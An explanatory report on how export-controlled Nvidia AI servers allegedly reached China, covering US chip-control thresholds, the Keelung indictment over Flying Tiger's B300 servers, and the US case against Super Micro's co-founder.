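# Diversion of Nvidia AI servers from Taiwan to China, and the other routes by which advanced hardware reaches Chinese firms

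## What is restricted, and why does it pass through Taiwan?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it still bars the newest generation. Servers built around those chips still reach Chinese buyers. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 servers with the B300, a current chip from the American company Nvidia, had reached mainland China (Associated Press, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). The charges have not yet been tested at trial. Nvidia denies knowingly diverting anything, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges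 chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

### Chips, servers and the measure regulators use

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI model. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw video-game images. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, describes advanced GPUs as the hardware foundation of modern AI. An AI server is a computer that usually holds eight of these chips, along with ordinary processors, memory, network links and cooling. Data centres install whole servers, so smugglers and prosecutors count servers, but the US rules are based on the chips inside them.

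Four Nvidia chips come up repeatedly. The H100 is the oldest and the usual baseline for comparison. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed but has more memory, so it can hold more of a model at once and spend less time waiting for data. The B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell, which Nvidia released in 2024, and the B300 is its improved successor. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (memory stacked right beside the processor) and a speed of 14 petaFLOPS, or 14,000 trillion operations a second, on four-bit numbers.

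Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, reports that the B300 already accounts for most of the computing capacity Nvidia sells. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into H100-equivalents based on its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and it puts the world's total computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

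Regulators need one number that ranks chips whoever makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, uses total processing performance, or TPP. The control entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090 and reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), has the formula:

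TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The regulator calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the chip's processing units. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and each step computes D = A × B + C. The 2 follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a data sheet usually includes it already. For the H100 that speed is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which also works out to 16,000 each.

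Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring well merely because it works on shorter numbers. A processor that does twice as many operations at half the length has the same TPP as before. The B300's 14,000 trillion operations at four bits come to 56,000, about three and a half times the H100. (Epoch's ratio between the two chips may come out differently, since it compares them at eight bits.)

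A data-centre chip needs a licence for China once its TPP reaches 4,800. The H100 and H200 have more than three times that TPP, and the B300 has nearly twelve times. Data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also need a licence if their performance density (TPP divided by silicon area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which covers most gaming cards. The controls also apply to any computer that contains a listed chip, so building the chip into a server does not avoid them.

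Those thresholds are in the February 2025 text. The November 2026 rule on remote access still uses entry 3A090 to define its scope, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### How the controls grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them by China's military modernisation and its strategy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology is supposed to serve the armed forces as well. The rule created control entries for advanced chips and for computers containing them, and separately restricted goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The chip entry covered only products that exceeded limits on both performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips pass data to each other. Nvidia could therefore keep selling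 in China by slowing the links between chips, as it did with the H800, a version of the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule removed the bandwidth test and added the performance density test. According to a lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries and territories, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Applications for most of those places began with a presumption of approval, but BIS presumes denial for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.

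Some companies had asked for longer notice before such rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Another complaint was that only a few specialists could understand the rules, so small and medium-sized firms would either break them unknowingly or turn away lawful business. BIS disagreed that the rules were so difficult, though it simplified some of the calculations and published five new "red flags", warning signs for sellers to look for in an order. The complaint deserves some weight here because some of the firms that handle servers between the factory and the data centre have no export lawyer.

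The US both tightened and loosened its chip controls in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In April the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit under the 2023 limits, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The H20 requirement shut Nvidia out of the legal Chinese market for some months. The government then relented, and in August the White House announced a deal under which Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell such chips in China and give 15% of the proceeds to the US government, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

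The opening had little effect. Senator Mike Rounds said in December 2025, after meeting with Huang, that Nvidia was not then selling chips in China. Huang argued that Chinese customers would not accept a degraded product. Beijing also urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20 and buy domestic chips, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could lawfully buy the weaker H20 at best, while the H100, the H200 and both Blackwell models stayed under the presumption of denial. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for the H200 but left the policy on Blackwell unchanged.

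### Why American rules reach a server in Taiwan

American law covers a server assembled in Taiwan and flown to Shenzhen, even if it never enters the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to exports from the United States, re-exports (shipments of controlled goods from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover an item made abroad if its makers relied on certain American technology or software, or on a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in factories that use many American tools. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of this provision, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

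US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sending a server there without a licence already breaks them. The regulations list Macau separately but treat it the same way, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also makes clear. A trader might still like to treat Hong Kong as neutral ground, because it is a separate customs territory and borders Shenzhen, where much of the Chinese resale market operates.

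The restrictions depend on ownership as well as geography. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm therefore faces the same restriction as its parent. BIS repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026).

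Buyers without a Chinese parent company faced fewer restrictions in some third countries. Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the 2023 list of destinations that required a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for the top chips everywhere in the world, but BIS never enforced it. For most of the period in which the known cases arose, a seller could ship a server to any of those five countries without a licence if it had no reason to know that the server was really for a Chinese company. The control therefore depended on buyers telling the truth about themselves and about where the server would stay. BIS has since added a licence requirement for all of these countries except Japan, in the November 2026 rule.

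### From the factory to the end user

Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the design of a B300 to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC or a specialist firm then mounts the processor and its stacks of memory side by side on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. The finished GPUs go to server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Gigabyte, which are Taiwanese, and Super Micro, a Californian company with operations in Taiwan. They add CPUs, storage, power supplies and cooling from other suppliers and sell the complete machine, sometimes directly to a large cloud company and sometimes through a distributor and then a reseller to the organisation that will run it.

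Many cases lead back to Taiwan because most advanced chips are made there and many server makers are based there. A server bound for a legitimate customer in Tokyo and one bound for a broker in Shenzhen can therefore leave similar premises with similar paperwork. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* adds that Taiwan, being at the centre of the supply chain, has its own interest in showing that goods are not diverted on the way through.

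Nvidia's knowledge of a particular machine thins out as the machine moves down the chain:

| Stage | Who holds the goods | What Nvidia can know |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC and packaging firms | Nearly everything, since they work to Nvidia's order |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Gigabyte, Super Micro | The server maker, and the customer it names |
| Distribution | Distributor, then perhaps a reseller | Names and addresses on documents |
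| Delivery | The declared end user | What an inspector finds on the day of a visit |
| After delivery | Whoever runs the server, or sells it on | Very little, unless the operator asks for support |

Nvidia's oversight first breaks down when the server maker sells to a distributor. Until then, Nvidia deals with a company it knows and can withhold chips if the stated customer looks doubtful. According to a Keelung prosecutors' document cited by the Associated Press, any sale of high-end servers requires a strict review, and company staff must visit a client that buys more than eight. But such a review checks the customer named in the paperwork. If the distributor or reseller has given a false name, even a careful reviewer will check the wrong company, or one that exists mainly to pass the check.

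A second break comes after delivery. Huang told the senators that servers often sit in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before being set up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). An inspector can at least confirm that a running server is there, but can't tell what is in a box without permission to open it. Huang said this had happened with one buyer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, which blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and which Nvidia then stopped supplying. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips; the Justice Department is investigating. He placed the leak somewhere with "our customers' customers' customer", which matches the lower rows of the table, though as Nvidia's chief executive he had an obvious reason to place it far from the company.

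Nvidia told Reuters that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, which leaves it some control after a sale. It also said that diversion becomes "a recipe for failure" as systems grow larger and more complex. The Next Web says this may be true of a whole data centre, but that a determined buyer could keep 74 servers running without official help. That seems right, and Nvidia's refusal probably does more to deter a company that wants thousands of linked machines than one that wants a few dozen.

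### What a B300 server costs in China

The diversion trade depends on a price gap between China and the United States. In July 2025 an eight-chip B200 server sold in China for 3 to 3.5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $490,000), roughly 50% more than in the United States, according to Financial Times figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The seller could make a profit of more than $100,000 on each machine. Late that year, according to The Standard, a newer B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in the United States, so the premium on that model was at first fairly small.

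By April 2026 the price of a server in China had risen to about 7 million yuan ($1 million), against $550,000 in the United States. Four industry sources told Reuters that a crackdown on smuggling had dried up supply, and singled out the charges US prosecutors brought in March against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. Demand was also climbing. Morgan Stanley estimated that in a year Chinese AI models had gone from 5% to 32% of the world's usage of tokens, the small units of text that models process. The H200 had yet to ship to China despite approval from both governments. Companies that could not afford a server rented one, for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan pays for itself in about three years.

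Later quotations are much higher. Thubron cites a Financial Times report of more than 8 million yuan. In November 2026, Washington Post reporters visited Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, and heard prices of $3 million to $3.4 million, which *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts at five to six times the American level. The American figure, $500,000 to $600,000, is an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, because Nvidia does not publish a price. A trader surnamed Wu said that the same server had cost $2 million two months earlier and worried that demand would fall beyond a certain price, according to *WP*, The Insider's Russian-language account of the Post's findings. The account also notes that Chinese law does not forbid the sale, so the dealer runs little legal risk in China.

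The April price is a better basis for estimates than the November prices, which are only what sellers asked, with no documented sale at that level. Dealers showed their goods only after prepayment, and the reporters could not confirm that any B300 servers were in stock, although they did see lesser Nvidia cards, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, a Bulgarian summary. Some dealers partly attributed the high prices to uncertainty over Nvidia's leadership, which was in turmoil that month, so those prices may not last. The April price leaves about $450,000 per server, before the costs of moving it, for the people along the route to share.

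## How did servers leave Taiwan for China in the Keelung case?

Taiwanese prosecutors accuse the people behind Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, of profiting from that price gap by reselling 74 B300 servers to buyers in mainland China in early 2026. The group allegedly made $21,205,531 after paying for the goods, or about $287,000 per server. The total comes from *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao that summarises a press release from the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office.

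The office filed its indictment on 24 August 2026, and no court has yet tested it at trial. By mid-November the Keelung District Court had held two preparatory hearings to establish what the two sides dispute, and two of the accused had denied the charges there. Most public information about the scheme is therefore the prosecutors' account.

### From a drug investigation to an Nvidia manager

The case began when coast guard officers investigating drug smuggling noticed that a man surnamed Yu was using false documents to declare high-end AI servers for export to China, according to *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Yu runs a customs clearance firm, Chance See International. 林 (2026) reports in *輝達晶片高階AI伺服器遭偽報出口中國！ 3業者遭基檢聲押禁見* that investigators searched 12 places on 20 May 2026. Coast guard photographs in Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip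 smuggling case* show Super Micro servers in a Keelung warehouse on the same day.

Early on 21 May prosecutors asked the court to detain Yu; Wang, the head of the trading company Long Wins; and Chen, the president of Flying Tiger. The court agreed. The Taipei Times article *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called the case Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling.

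Investigators then turned from the exporters to the sellers, because they found it suspicious that Flying Tiger had managed to buy such machines at all. On 29 June they searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei. They also searched Albatron Technology, which distributes Super Micro's products, and Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space. 王 (2026), in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*, reports that they questioned six people and sought to detain three: Lin and another Wang, both senior sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary, and Lu, Albatron's chief executive.

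On 24 July investigators searched the home and workplace of a man surnamed Chang, and the court then detained him. The prosecutors' statement four days later did not name his employer, but Taiwan's Mirror Media identified him as an Nvidia employee. Nvidia would not confirm this at the time, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026), a Reuters report. The indictment describes Chang as a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office who dealt with its sales partners. He is the first Nvidia employee known to have been prosecuted over chip diversion.

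Press reports of the indictment disagree on whether prosecutors charged eight people or nine. *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, Central News Agency, 2026) gives enough detail to resolve this. Eight men face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports. A ninth, Ho, who heads Quintai Electronics, is charged only in a related case about money taken from Albatron. A second Chen at Flying Tiger, the person actually in charge there, is on the run and has not been indicted. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia or Super Micro as companies.

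| Defendant | Position | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Partner manager, Nvidia Taiwan | 5 years |
| Lin | Senior sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | 5 years |
| Wang | Senior sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | 5 years |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | 5 years |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger | 3 years |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | 3 years |
| Yu | Head of Chance See, a customs clearance firm | 18 months |
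| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron | Leniency |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics (related case only) | Probably leniency |

The first eight rows follow UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*. They also show how two seemingly conflicting reports can both be right. The Associated Press reports that prosecutors are seeking the five-year maximum for four defendants, while AFP's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that they are seeking "up to" five years for seven and leniency for two who confessed. Lu is one of those two, and by elimination the other should be Ho.

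Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence partly because they thought four of the men had behaved badly since the offence. Chang therefore faces a longer term than the Flying Tiger president, even though the president allegedly signed the false declaration.

### The review that Flying Tiger had to pass

To buy B300 servers from Nvidia and Super Micro, a buyer must get onto Nvidia's customer whitelist, then sign statements on who will use the machines and for what purpose. The buyer may not resell them. UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, the most detailed account of the indictment, lists four bodies that review each order: the Taiwan offices of Super Micro and Nvidia, and the two parent companies.

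Larger orders require an on-site check, for which both companies must send sales and technical staff to the place where the servers will run. Focus Taiwan and the Associated Press put the threshold at more than eight servers, but the Chinese accounts use a phrase (8台以上) that normally means eight or more. An order for 130 needed a visit under either threshold.

These rules are the companies' own policy. Breaking US export controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors charged the men with forging documents and with betraying the interests of Nvidia and Super Micro.

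Prosecutors allege that the plan began in February 2025, when the two Chens and some unidentified people arranged to control a company in Japan through which they could later send servers to China. If prosecutors can prove that date, the Japanese company will be strong evidence of intent, because a firm planning to run servers in Taiwan would not need a transfer point abroad. Prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger obtained its place on the whitelist.

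A buyer had appeared by July 2025. UDN describes him only as a man of unknown identity, whereas 葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, says he was Chinese. The Chens then allegedly brought in three men whose jobs gave them a role in the review. Lin, at Super Micro, told Flying Tiger how the review worked so that it could prepare the right documents in advance. He also contacted Chang at Nvidia to request an allocation of servers for Flying Tiger.

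Super Micro checks where a buyer's funds come from, and Flying Tiger allegedly could not have passed that check. Lu had Albatron buy the servers on Flying Tiger's behalf and advance the payment, so that Super Micro dealt with a distributor it already knew. The third man, Tsai of Chief Telecom, allegedly helped Flying Tiger appear to be renting a working machine room there.

On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's president filled in Super Micro's end-user statement. He named Flying Tiger as the end user and Chief Telecom's premises in Taiwan as the installation site. He promised that the company would not export the servers to anyone under US sanctions, and acknowledged that US export rules applied.

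### What the inspectors saw

Two days later, Chang, Lin, Lu and Wang of Long Wins visited Chief Telecom's premises with one of the two Chens (accounts differ on which) and with Nvidia and Super Micro staff who allegedly knew nothing of the plan.

According to prosecutors, Flying Tiger could not produce a lease for the site and offered a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead. They also say the rented area was plainly too small for the order. 葉 reports that its rack space, power supply and network bandwidth all fell well short of what 130 B300 servers needed.

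Prosecutors allege that Chang knew the quotation was being used in place of a lease and hid the shortage of space from Nvidia's reviewers, who believed the site was in order. He then allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the sale before the review was complete. Prosecutors also accuse him of concealing that Flying Tiger lacked the funds and that a Chinese company made the payment, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report. Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 servers.

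It is hard to see how the engineers could have missed the shortage of racks and power, since the rules required technical staff on the visit and checking for this would have been their job. Perhaps they relied on what Chang and Lin told them. If the shortage was harder to spot than prosecutors now suggest, that would help Chang's defence, since he works with sales partners and might have missed it too.

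Super Micro delivered the first servers in January 2026, four months after the inspection, so the inspectors could look only at an empty space and documents. UDN does not mention a second visit to confirm that the machines had arrived and were running.

### The routes to China

Super Micro delivered the order in January and March 2026, in three batches of 2, 64 and 64 servers. Flying Tiger's original buyer could not pay for the first batch. UDN reports that Flying Tiger feared losing its place on the whitelist if it failed to complete the purchase. Lu then allegedly introduced it to a customer in China.

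A second Chinese customer came through Wang of Long Wins, who asked his friend Wang, a manager at Super Micro, whether any servers were available. The manager found in the company's internal system that Albatron had some, and worked out that his colleague Lin was selling to China. He allegedly used this to demand some of the servers for his friend's client, and Lin gave him a share of the proceeds to keep him quiet.

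The two UDN accounts list the shipments but identify the buyers only as customer A (Flying Tiger's) and customer B (the Long Wins client). The last column is based on the usual eight chips per server.

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Route | Buyer | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Taiwan to mainland China | A | 128 |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | B | 208 |
| 2 February and later that month | 24 | Through Indonesia | A | 192 |
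| On to Hong Kong 11 April | 8 | Through Japan, then Hong Kong | B | 64 |
| Stopped before export | 56 | Declared for Japan | Intended for A | 448 |

The accounts differ on whether the last shipment through Indonesia left on 12 or 24 February. Otherwise the list matches the totals that prosecutors gave reporters: 50 servers through Indonesia, 16 directly, 8 through Japan and Hong Kong, and 56 stopped.

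Prosecutors published the number of servers but not chips. At eight chips per server, 592 of the 1,040 chips ordered reached China. Those 592 B300s are equivalent to roughly 2,100 H100s by the regulators' performance measure.

About two-thirds of the servers that arrived went through Indonesia. The Japanese company, which the Chens had allegedly set up for the purpose a year earlier, passed on only eight before the scheme collapsed. The direct shipment of 20 January is surprising, since a declaration for mainland China should draw the most attention. 林 reports that prosecutors suspected the exporters of disguising or relabelling the goods on customs papers, which may explain how the shipment got through.

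When Yu tried to send the final 56 servers to the Japanese company, customs officers noticed irregularities and demanded a permit from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, which licenses exports of strategic high-tech goods. Yu allegedly pasted together pages from Super Micro's website to make a false attachment for his application. This is probably what the Associated Press means by "fake websites". The investigation became public before the agency issued a permit, and the coast guard seized the servers in May.

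It is unclear why customs had not demanded a permit for the earlier shipments, at least one of which went to the same Japanese company.

The Next Web notes that prosecutors have put no value on the shipments. At the April prices reported by Reuters, the 56 seized servers would have cost about $31 million in the United States and sold for about $56 million in China.

### Who earned what

Prosecutors allege a profit of $287,000 a server. If Flying Tiger paid about the American price of $500,000 to $550,000, its customers paid around $800,000, leaving out freight and whatever Flying Tiger owed to others. That is between the Chinese prices of late 2025 and April 2026, which makes the prosecutors' figure believable.

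The insiders' known rewards were far smaller. Zaobao puts the performance bonuses of the two Super Micro managers at about $63,000 and $84,000. Lu expected NT$6 million (roughly $190,000) from Albatron but received just over NT$160,000 (about $5,000). No published account mentions a payment to Chang, and prosecutors may have to show a motive for him at trial.

In a related case, Lin, Lu and Ho also allegedly took about NT$39 million (a little over $1.2 million) out of Albatron between January and April 2026. Prosecutors say Ho issued four invoices for installing, cabling and configuring B300 servers, but that his company never did the work. The three face separate charges under Taiwan's securities law.

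### The answers of the accused and the companies

At the first hearing, on 16 October, Chang argued that the charges misunderstand his job and that Nvidia's approvals followed a set procedure in which he did not have the only say, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤：有一定程序非我說了算*. The judge wanted to know whether Nvidia itself had reviewed the matters raised in the indictment. Evidence that others at Nvidia saw the same papers and approved the sale anyway would help Chang, but the procedure would count against him if he had left unfavourable information out of the papers they saw.

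At the second hearing, on 16 November, Tsai denied the charges and compared Chief Telecom to a landlord. Customers in the industry often move their servers, he said, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. This reasonably explains why a data-centre company did not track where the machines went, but it does not address the allegation that he helped to stage the September visit. Lu, by contrast, has confessed and cooperated.

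Nvidia supports its employee, telling Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company had complained to political officials in Taiwan, who replied that they had no role in the proceedings. Nvidia also sought advice from TSMC, which declined to get involved. Nvidia said any company would make such contacts to provide information and look after an employee. Prosecutors responded that no official had intervened in their investigation, and they continue to call Chang the central figure in the release of the servers.

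The indictment lists the harm to Nvidia and Super Micro as damaged reputations, a fall in their share prices, and delayed deliveries because customs now inspects all such exports. Treating Nvidia as a victim is awkward for the prosecution, though, because the company is hardly a neutral witness. If Chang knew, Nvidia's review failed because of one of its own managers. In May, before Chang was detained, Huang had also publicly urged Super Micro to strengthen its due diligence.

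Super Micro, by contrast, told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two men, whom it now calls former employees. The company had good reason to be seen helping after the separate US charges against its co-founder in March.

### Why the review did not stop the order

The false papers were just a signed statement and a quotation passed off as a lease. If the prosecutors are right, the papers worked because several of the people responsible for checking them wanted the sale to go through. The two Super Micro managers earned a bonus that depended on the order closing. The Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes wrote that the compliance system "was defeated from the inside", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

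The same people would have handled any additional paperwork of the same kind. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia responded by cutting more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist. That reduces the number of buyers who might lie, but it would not have let Nvidia know where Flying Tiger's servers were in February. An inspection after delivery might have, since 16 of the machines had already gone to China by 20 January.

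The people who stopped a shipment had no stake in the sale. A customs officer asked for a government permit, and the coast guard came across Yu while looking for something else. On this record, neither was a reliable barrier, because 74 servers had already left Taiwan, some directly for the mainland.

Because the case began by accident, it is also a limited guide to others. A scheme with eight or more participants in half a dozen companies leaves messages, invoices and people willing to confess, so it is easier to prosecute than a trader working alone with a false address. Such schemes may therefore be over-represented among the cases that reach court. One chance discovery is not enough to estimate how many similar shipments customs has missed, or to tell whether most of the traffic from Taiwan goes through Indonesia or only most of Flying Tiger's did.

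The verdict on Chang will affect what others should learn from the case. If he knowingly hid the defects, the sellers' problem is mainly dishonest staff and the bonuses that tempt them. If he is acquitted because he was also fooled, that would be more troubling for the review itself, since it would mean that a quotation and an undersized room can get 130 servers past honest staff.

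## How have companies in Southeast Asia served as intermediaries?

In the Keelung case, a Taiwanese firm allegedly bought servers under false pretences, and 50 of them passed through Indonesia. In several larger cases, the buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. It ordered servers in its own name, told the seller it would run them itself, and took delivery in a country where US rules allowed the sale. In some of these cases the servers then allegedly went on to China, and in others the seller could not confirm where all of them were.

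This makes the first half of the journey look lawful. Until 19 November 2026, when new US licence rules for the region took effect, such a sale needed no licence if the buyer was what it claimed to be. A customs officer who opened the crate would have found the goods listed in the papers, bound for the company named there. The promise about what would happen to them later was false. The servers then left for China from a country whose law might not forbid it. Malaysia's government acknowledged in November 2026 that it had no specific law to stop the physical re-export of chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

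Large orders could also be legitimate. Governments in the region want their own data centres, and a cloud company, which rents out computing power, may need thousands of chips. Until the November rules, it could generally rent them to Chinese customers too, as long as the machines stayed where they were. A seller therefore could not tell much from the size of an order or a list of Chinese clients. It had to check whether the machines were still in place months later, which sellers were badly equipped to do.

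### The indictment of Super Micro's co-founder

In the largest of these cases, US prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with Super Micro in March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the company's Taiwan office (he is not the Nvidia manager of the same surname in the Keelung case). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Sun has since pleaded guilty, and no jury has yet heard the case.

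According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for the firm's own use. The defendants and the executives then allegedly prepared false records so that Super Micro would approve the allocation. Once the servers arrived, Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors say the group used encrypted messaging apps to decide how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to send them.

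Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. An official checking exports in Taiwan would therefore have seen an established manufacturer sending machines to a real customer in a permitted country. The Keelung exporters, by contrast, allegedly made false declarations to Taiwanese customs, which officers could have detected.

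Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that "massive quantities" of them went to China, but it gives a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least about $510 million worth went there. Press reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as diverted, but that is the most that could have gone to China through these sales. Prosecutors may have unpublished evidence about the remaining $2 billion.

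That burst of orders was probably timed to the AI Diffusion Rule, which had been due to take effect in mid-May 2025 before it was abandoned. Buyers who meant to send servers to China had good reason to order before then, but so did honest data-centre companies. The surge alone was therefore weak evidence of diversion.

### Dummy servers in the warehouse

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 early on. Sales to Company-1 were nearly $100 million in the quarter to June 2024, and at one point it was Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer. The rapid growth led Super Micro to audit Company-1 and pause shipments that October, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The compliance team paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold.

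Prosecutors say that Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang worked to remove these holds. Chang allegedly helped Company-1's executives control what the auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The leases were meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Flying Tiger allegedly used a price quotation for the same purpose. In both cases, the reviewers accepted rented floor space as a sign that the machines would stay.

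By August 2025, when Super Micro audited Company-1 again, the defendants had allegedly sent the real servers to China and had thousands of non-working replicas set up where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. Company-1 also allegedly paid to have one of the auditors entertained away from the site. Several days later, BIS asked for all shipments to Company-1 to stop, and the request was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

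The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for it. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. Prosecutors say Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters report.

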